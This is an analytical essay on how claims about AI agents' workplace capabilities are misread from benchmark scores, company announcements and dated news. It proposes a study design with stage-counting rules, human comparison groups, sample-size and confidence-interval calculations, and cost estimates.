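OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as handling "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Its supporting evidence includes a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's results table labels this a "partial score", which includes credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not the share of tasks the model finished.

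The share of tasks an agent finishes could be much lower than its average score with partial credit. On Agents' Last Exam in June, the leading agent averaged 42.8% with partial credit but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. In its announcement, OpenAI also reports a score of 40.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's internal data-science tasks, which gives a firm more reason to be cautious about handing over its data analysis.

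### Counts without a total

In March 2026 C.H. Robinson announced that hundreds of connected AI agents were working "across the shipment lifecycle". The evidence fits this claim if it means only that agents take part in most stages. The number of agents adds little information, because it depends on what the company counts as one agent. The chief executive puts the number at "30-plus" in McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*, and Food Logistics' *C.H. Robinson Launches AI-Powered Service for 24/7 Supply Chain Execution* reports "dozens". Growth may explain some of the difference between these figures and the hundreds announced in March.

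Counts of activity are easier to interpret when compared with a total. According to S&P Global (2025), one of the company's agents captured 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call in September 2025. Food Logistics reports that the company handles 37 million shipments a year, or about 3.1 million a month. Even if every update concerned a different shipment, the agent would have covered only about 10% of an average month's shipments.

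One of C.H. Robinson's figures has a denominator. The company says it has automated 95% of its checks on missed pickups of smaller loads that share a lorry, and that this saves over 350 hours of manual work a day. This is good evidence that agents have taken over one task, but it doesn't show how often they resolved the missed pickup without a person, or what share of all shipments they handled alone.

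### The best model read as agents in general

Claims about "agents" in general often rest on the best model's results. In *ORGWorld*, the best model solved 69.6% of the simulated workdays, but most of the others solved fewer than 20%. A firm that buys a product built on a cheaper model shouldn't expect results as good as the best model's.

Chance also tends to slightly inflate the best score on a leaderboard. Suppose 20 agents would each complete 40% of projects in the long run. If chance affected their scores independently, the highest score on a set of 240 projects would average about 46%. Running the winner again on new projects would remove this bias.

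Results vary between firms as well as between models. Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the copilot* that some organisations have doubled productivity across meaningful parts of their teams, while others have seen little effect or negative returns. A claim based on the most successful firms may therefore be wrong for most others.

Sceptical claims can go beyond the evidence too. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) bases its headline on a single benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. That month the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about 16% of projects, so a headline based on that test would have given a failure rate of about 84%. Neither figure is a failure rate for "real job tasks" in general.

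### Old scores read as current ones

Dunham (2026) reported on 16 June, in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, that even the most advanced agents completed less than 5% of Remote Labor Index projects and that the best score had "barely moved" since late 2025. A Scale AI researcher concluded that agents "can do augmentation, but not automation as of now."

The figure was accurate for the agents on the leaderboard but out of date as a measure of the best available models. The leader was still Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The July results included Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%), which were both available in June, and Claude Fable 5 (about 16%). By November the best score was 41.3%. Progress therefore seemed to have stalled in June partly because testing lagged behind model releases.

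The researcher also advised firms to base decisions on existing proof rather than projections. This is reasonable for decisions a firm can reverse next month, but a firm that used the June figure to plan its 2027 staffing would have been badly misled within five months.

*Beyond the Hype*, from the United Nations University, reports that "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". That figure comes from the first round of the index, and the best score is now more than sixteen times the 2.5% the article cites. The article warned that the gap was closing, but the page has no date, so someone who finds it in December 2026 could easily take the old figure as current.

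Optimists also use old figures. OpenAI's *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team* cites METR's August 2025 time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and suggests that as horizons lengthen, the whole software lifecycle is "potentially in scope" for AI assistance. The horizon is now up to 27 hours, so the cited figure is too low for current agents. The reasoning is still weak, because a longer horizon on separate tasks doesn't show that an agent can complete a chain of linked stages.

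### The missing figures

Some of these claims may be true on a stronger reading than their evidence supports. The last column of this table gives the figures that would help to show it:

| Claim | Reading it needs | Does the evidence fit? | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopopolo, February 2026: a product with no hand-written code | Stage coverage | Yes | Corrections by engineers, and a comparable team's hours |
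| Shumer, February 2026: not needed for technical work | Unassisted share | For one person's job | Interventions across many people's work |
| C.H. Robinson, March 2026: agents across the shipment lifecycle | Stage coverage | Yes | Share of shipments completed without a person |
| Dunham, June 2026: agents complete under 5% of projects | Full completion | Only for the agents tested | Scores for the newest models |
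| Kartik, September 2026: requirements to platform in four weeks | Full completion | For one project | Staff hours, and the projects that failed |
| Latent Space, 2026: entire systems in one shot | Full completion and unassisted share | No | Abandoned attempts and interventions |

### Following real projects

To test the claim that agents handle most stages, researchers would need to collect these figures for the same set of projects. They should choose the projects before anyone knows how the work will turn out, for instance by taking every fifth project that each firm accepts over six months. They should also keep projects that clients cancel or that staff take away from the agent, since leaving those out would remove many of the failures. In logistics, they would also have to define a project, perhaps as one shipment from order to delivery.

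The researchers would next publish the list of stages and the rule for counting a stage as handled. A reasonable rule is that the agent handles a stage if nobody corrects, redirects or takes over its work there. The agent would count as handling most of a project if it handled more than half of the stages, the client accepted the result, and no serious defect appeared within 90 days.

The rule matters a great deal, as the log of one invented software project shows:

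| Stage | What people did | Time | Handled by the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Interviewed the client and wrote the brief | 9 hours | No |
| Design | Approved the agent's plan unchanged | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Building | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| Testing | Corrected a test for refunds | 90 minutes | No |
| Release | Entered a password and gave permission | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Upkeep for 90 days | Nothing | 0 | Yes |

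The agent handled four of the six stages, so this project counts towards "most". If an approval also disqualifies a stage, the agent handled only two, and the project doesn't count. Both rules are defensible, since some firms will insist on approving a release however good the agent is. But researchers who chose the rule after seeing the log could get the result they wanted.

The log also shows that people spent 11 hours on the project. If similar projects take 40 hours without an agent, the agent saved 72.5% of the labour. Most of the 11 hours went into the requirements, which a count of stages would not show.

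In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures that would help here. The measures are designed for research at AI companies, but most would work elsewhere. They recommend using software to track how researchers spend their time, which would be more reliable than asking them afterwards. They also suggest reviewing past work to see how effective human oversight was. In a study of projects, an independent reviewer could re-examine a sample of accepted work and count the faults that staff and clients had missed. Chan and colleagues expect reviewing past work to take companies more effort than the other oversight measures they propose.

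The real client, who has to pay for the work and use it, should judge the result. Some clients are stricter than others, and some will accept a faulty product because they are in a hurry, so a second reviewer who doesn't know whether an agent did the work would make the results easier to compare.

### Comparing agents with people

Without a human comparison group, we can't tell whether a project the agent failed would also have been too hard for people. When METR asked maintainers to review human-written code that their projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68% of it. An agent with a 60% acceptance rate would look fairly good compared with that human rate, even though it would look poor against a standard of 100%.

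The researchers should assign projects to the two groups at random. Otherwise the agents might get the easier ones, as may have happened with C.H. Robinson's shipments.

It may be hard to find a human group that works without AI. METR's trials of programming tools ran into this problem because the people who benefit most from agents are reluctant to give them up. A practical alternative is to compare two ways of using agents. In one group, the agent would lead and people would step in only when it asked for help or failed. In the other, people would lead and use agents as they normally do. This would show whether firms gain anything by letting agents run most of the project, though it wouldn't measure how many hours agents save compared with using no AI.

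### How many projects are enough?

A success rate from a limited number of projects is only an estimate. If an agent completes a share p of n projects, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For Claude Fable 5.2's 99 out of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, the interval runs from about 35% to 48%. For GPT-6 Astra's 8 out of 101 assignments in *SWE-CoWork*, it runs from about 4% to 15%.

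Both intervals lie below 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why neither agent completed most of the projects. The intervals account only for chance in which projects the researchers picked, not for a biased choice of projects or mistakes in grading. They also don't show how the agents would do in a different line of work.

To support the word "most", a study has to show that the true rate is above 50%. Let p₀ be 50% and p₁ the agent's true rate. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of projects that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

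n = (1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

If the true rate is 60%, this comes to (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01, or about 194 projects. The agent would have to succeed on at least 111 of them. The number needed depends heavily on how far the true rate is above half:

| True success rate | Projects needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures hold only if the projects are independent. Projects from the same firm probably aren't, because they share staff, tools and clients. If each firm supplies m projects and the correlation between their results is r, the sample must be larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten projects per firm and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, and the study needs about 369 projects from 37 firms. Separate claims about software, data analysis and logistics would require three such samples, or about 1,100 projects.

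The comparison with people would need even more projects, about 564 in each group to tell a 60% acceptance rate from 68%. A smaller study could still give a useful estimate of the hours saved if projects of the same kind take similar amounts of time.

### Cost and confidentiality

The human work would probably be the largest expense. If an average project takes 100 hours at $75 an hour, 194 projects in a human comparison group would cost about $1.5 million. The Remote Labor Index avoided most of this expense by buying finished work cheaply, but nobody can log interventions or follow up defects on a project that has already ended. Studying projects that firms need anyway would be cheaper, because the researchers would pay only for the logging, the second review and the follow-up.

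The study also has to count the cost of the agents, including failed attempts. Latent Space estimates that GPT-6 Astra costs $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens. But the writers often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which would cost $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. The most useful figure for a client is the total cost of all attempts, including the time people spend on them, divided by the number of accepted projects.

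Many firms would refuse to publish their clients' requirements or their own defects. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the sensitive measures only with outside auditors or government officials, and recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. In this study, an auditor could read the full logs and publish only the totals. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access is possible, but also that a company may later redact much of the best evidence. The firms should therefore agree before the study starts that the auditor will publish the number of projects, failures and interventions, whatever the results.

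### Results that age quickly

With six months of projects and 90 days of follow-up, the study would take about nine months. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow more than fivefold in that time. The study's results would then be reliable, but many firms would already have replaced the agents it tested.

To report results sooner, the study could keep adding new projects every month, record which model and scaffold worked on each one, and publish the acceptance results before the follow-up ends. This would be better than shortening the follow-up, which would miss defects that appear late. Readers could see the trend, although each month's estimate would be less precise. With 40 projects a month and a 60% success rate, the 95% confidence interval for a single month would run from about 45% to 74%.

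The projects also go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. If clients do the easy jobs with AI and hire people for the rest, a fixed set of old projects will contain a larger share of easy work than the current market does. An agent's score on the old set could then rise while its success rate on newly commissioned projects stayed the same. Drawing new projects each month would keep the sample current, and rerunning a small private set of old ones would show how much of any change in scores came from the agents.
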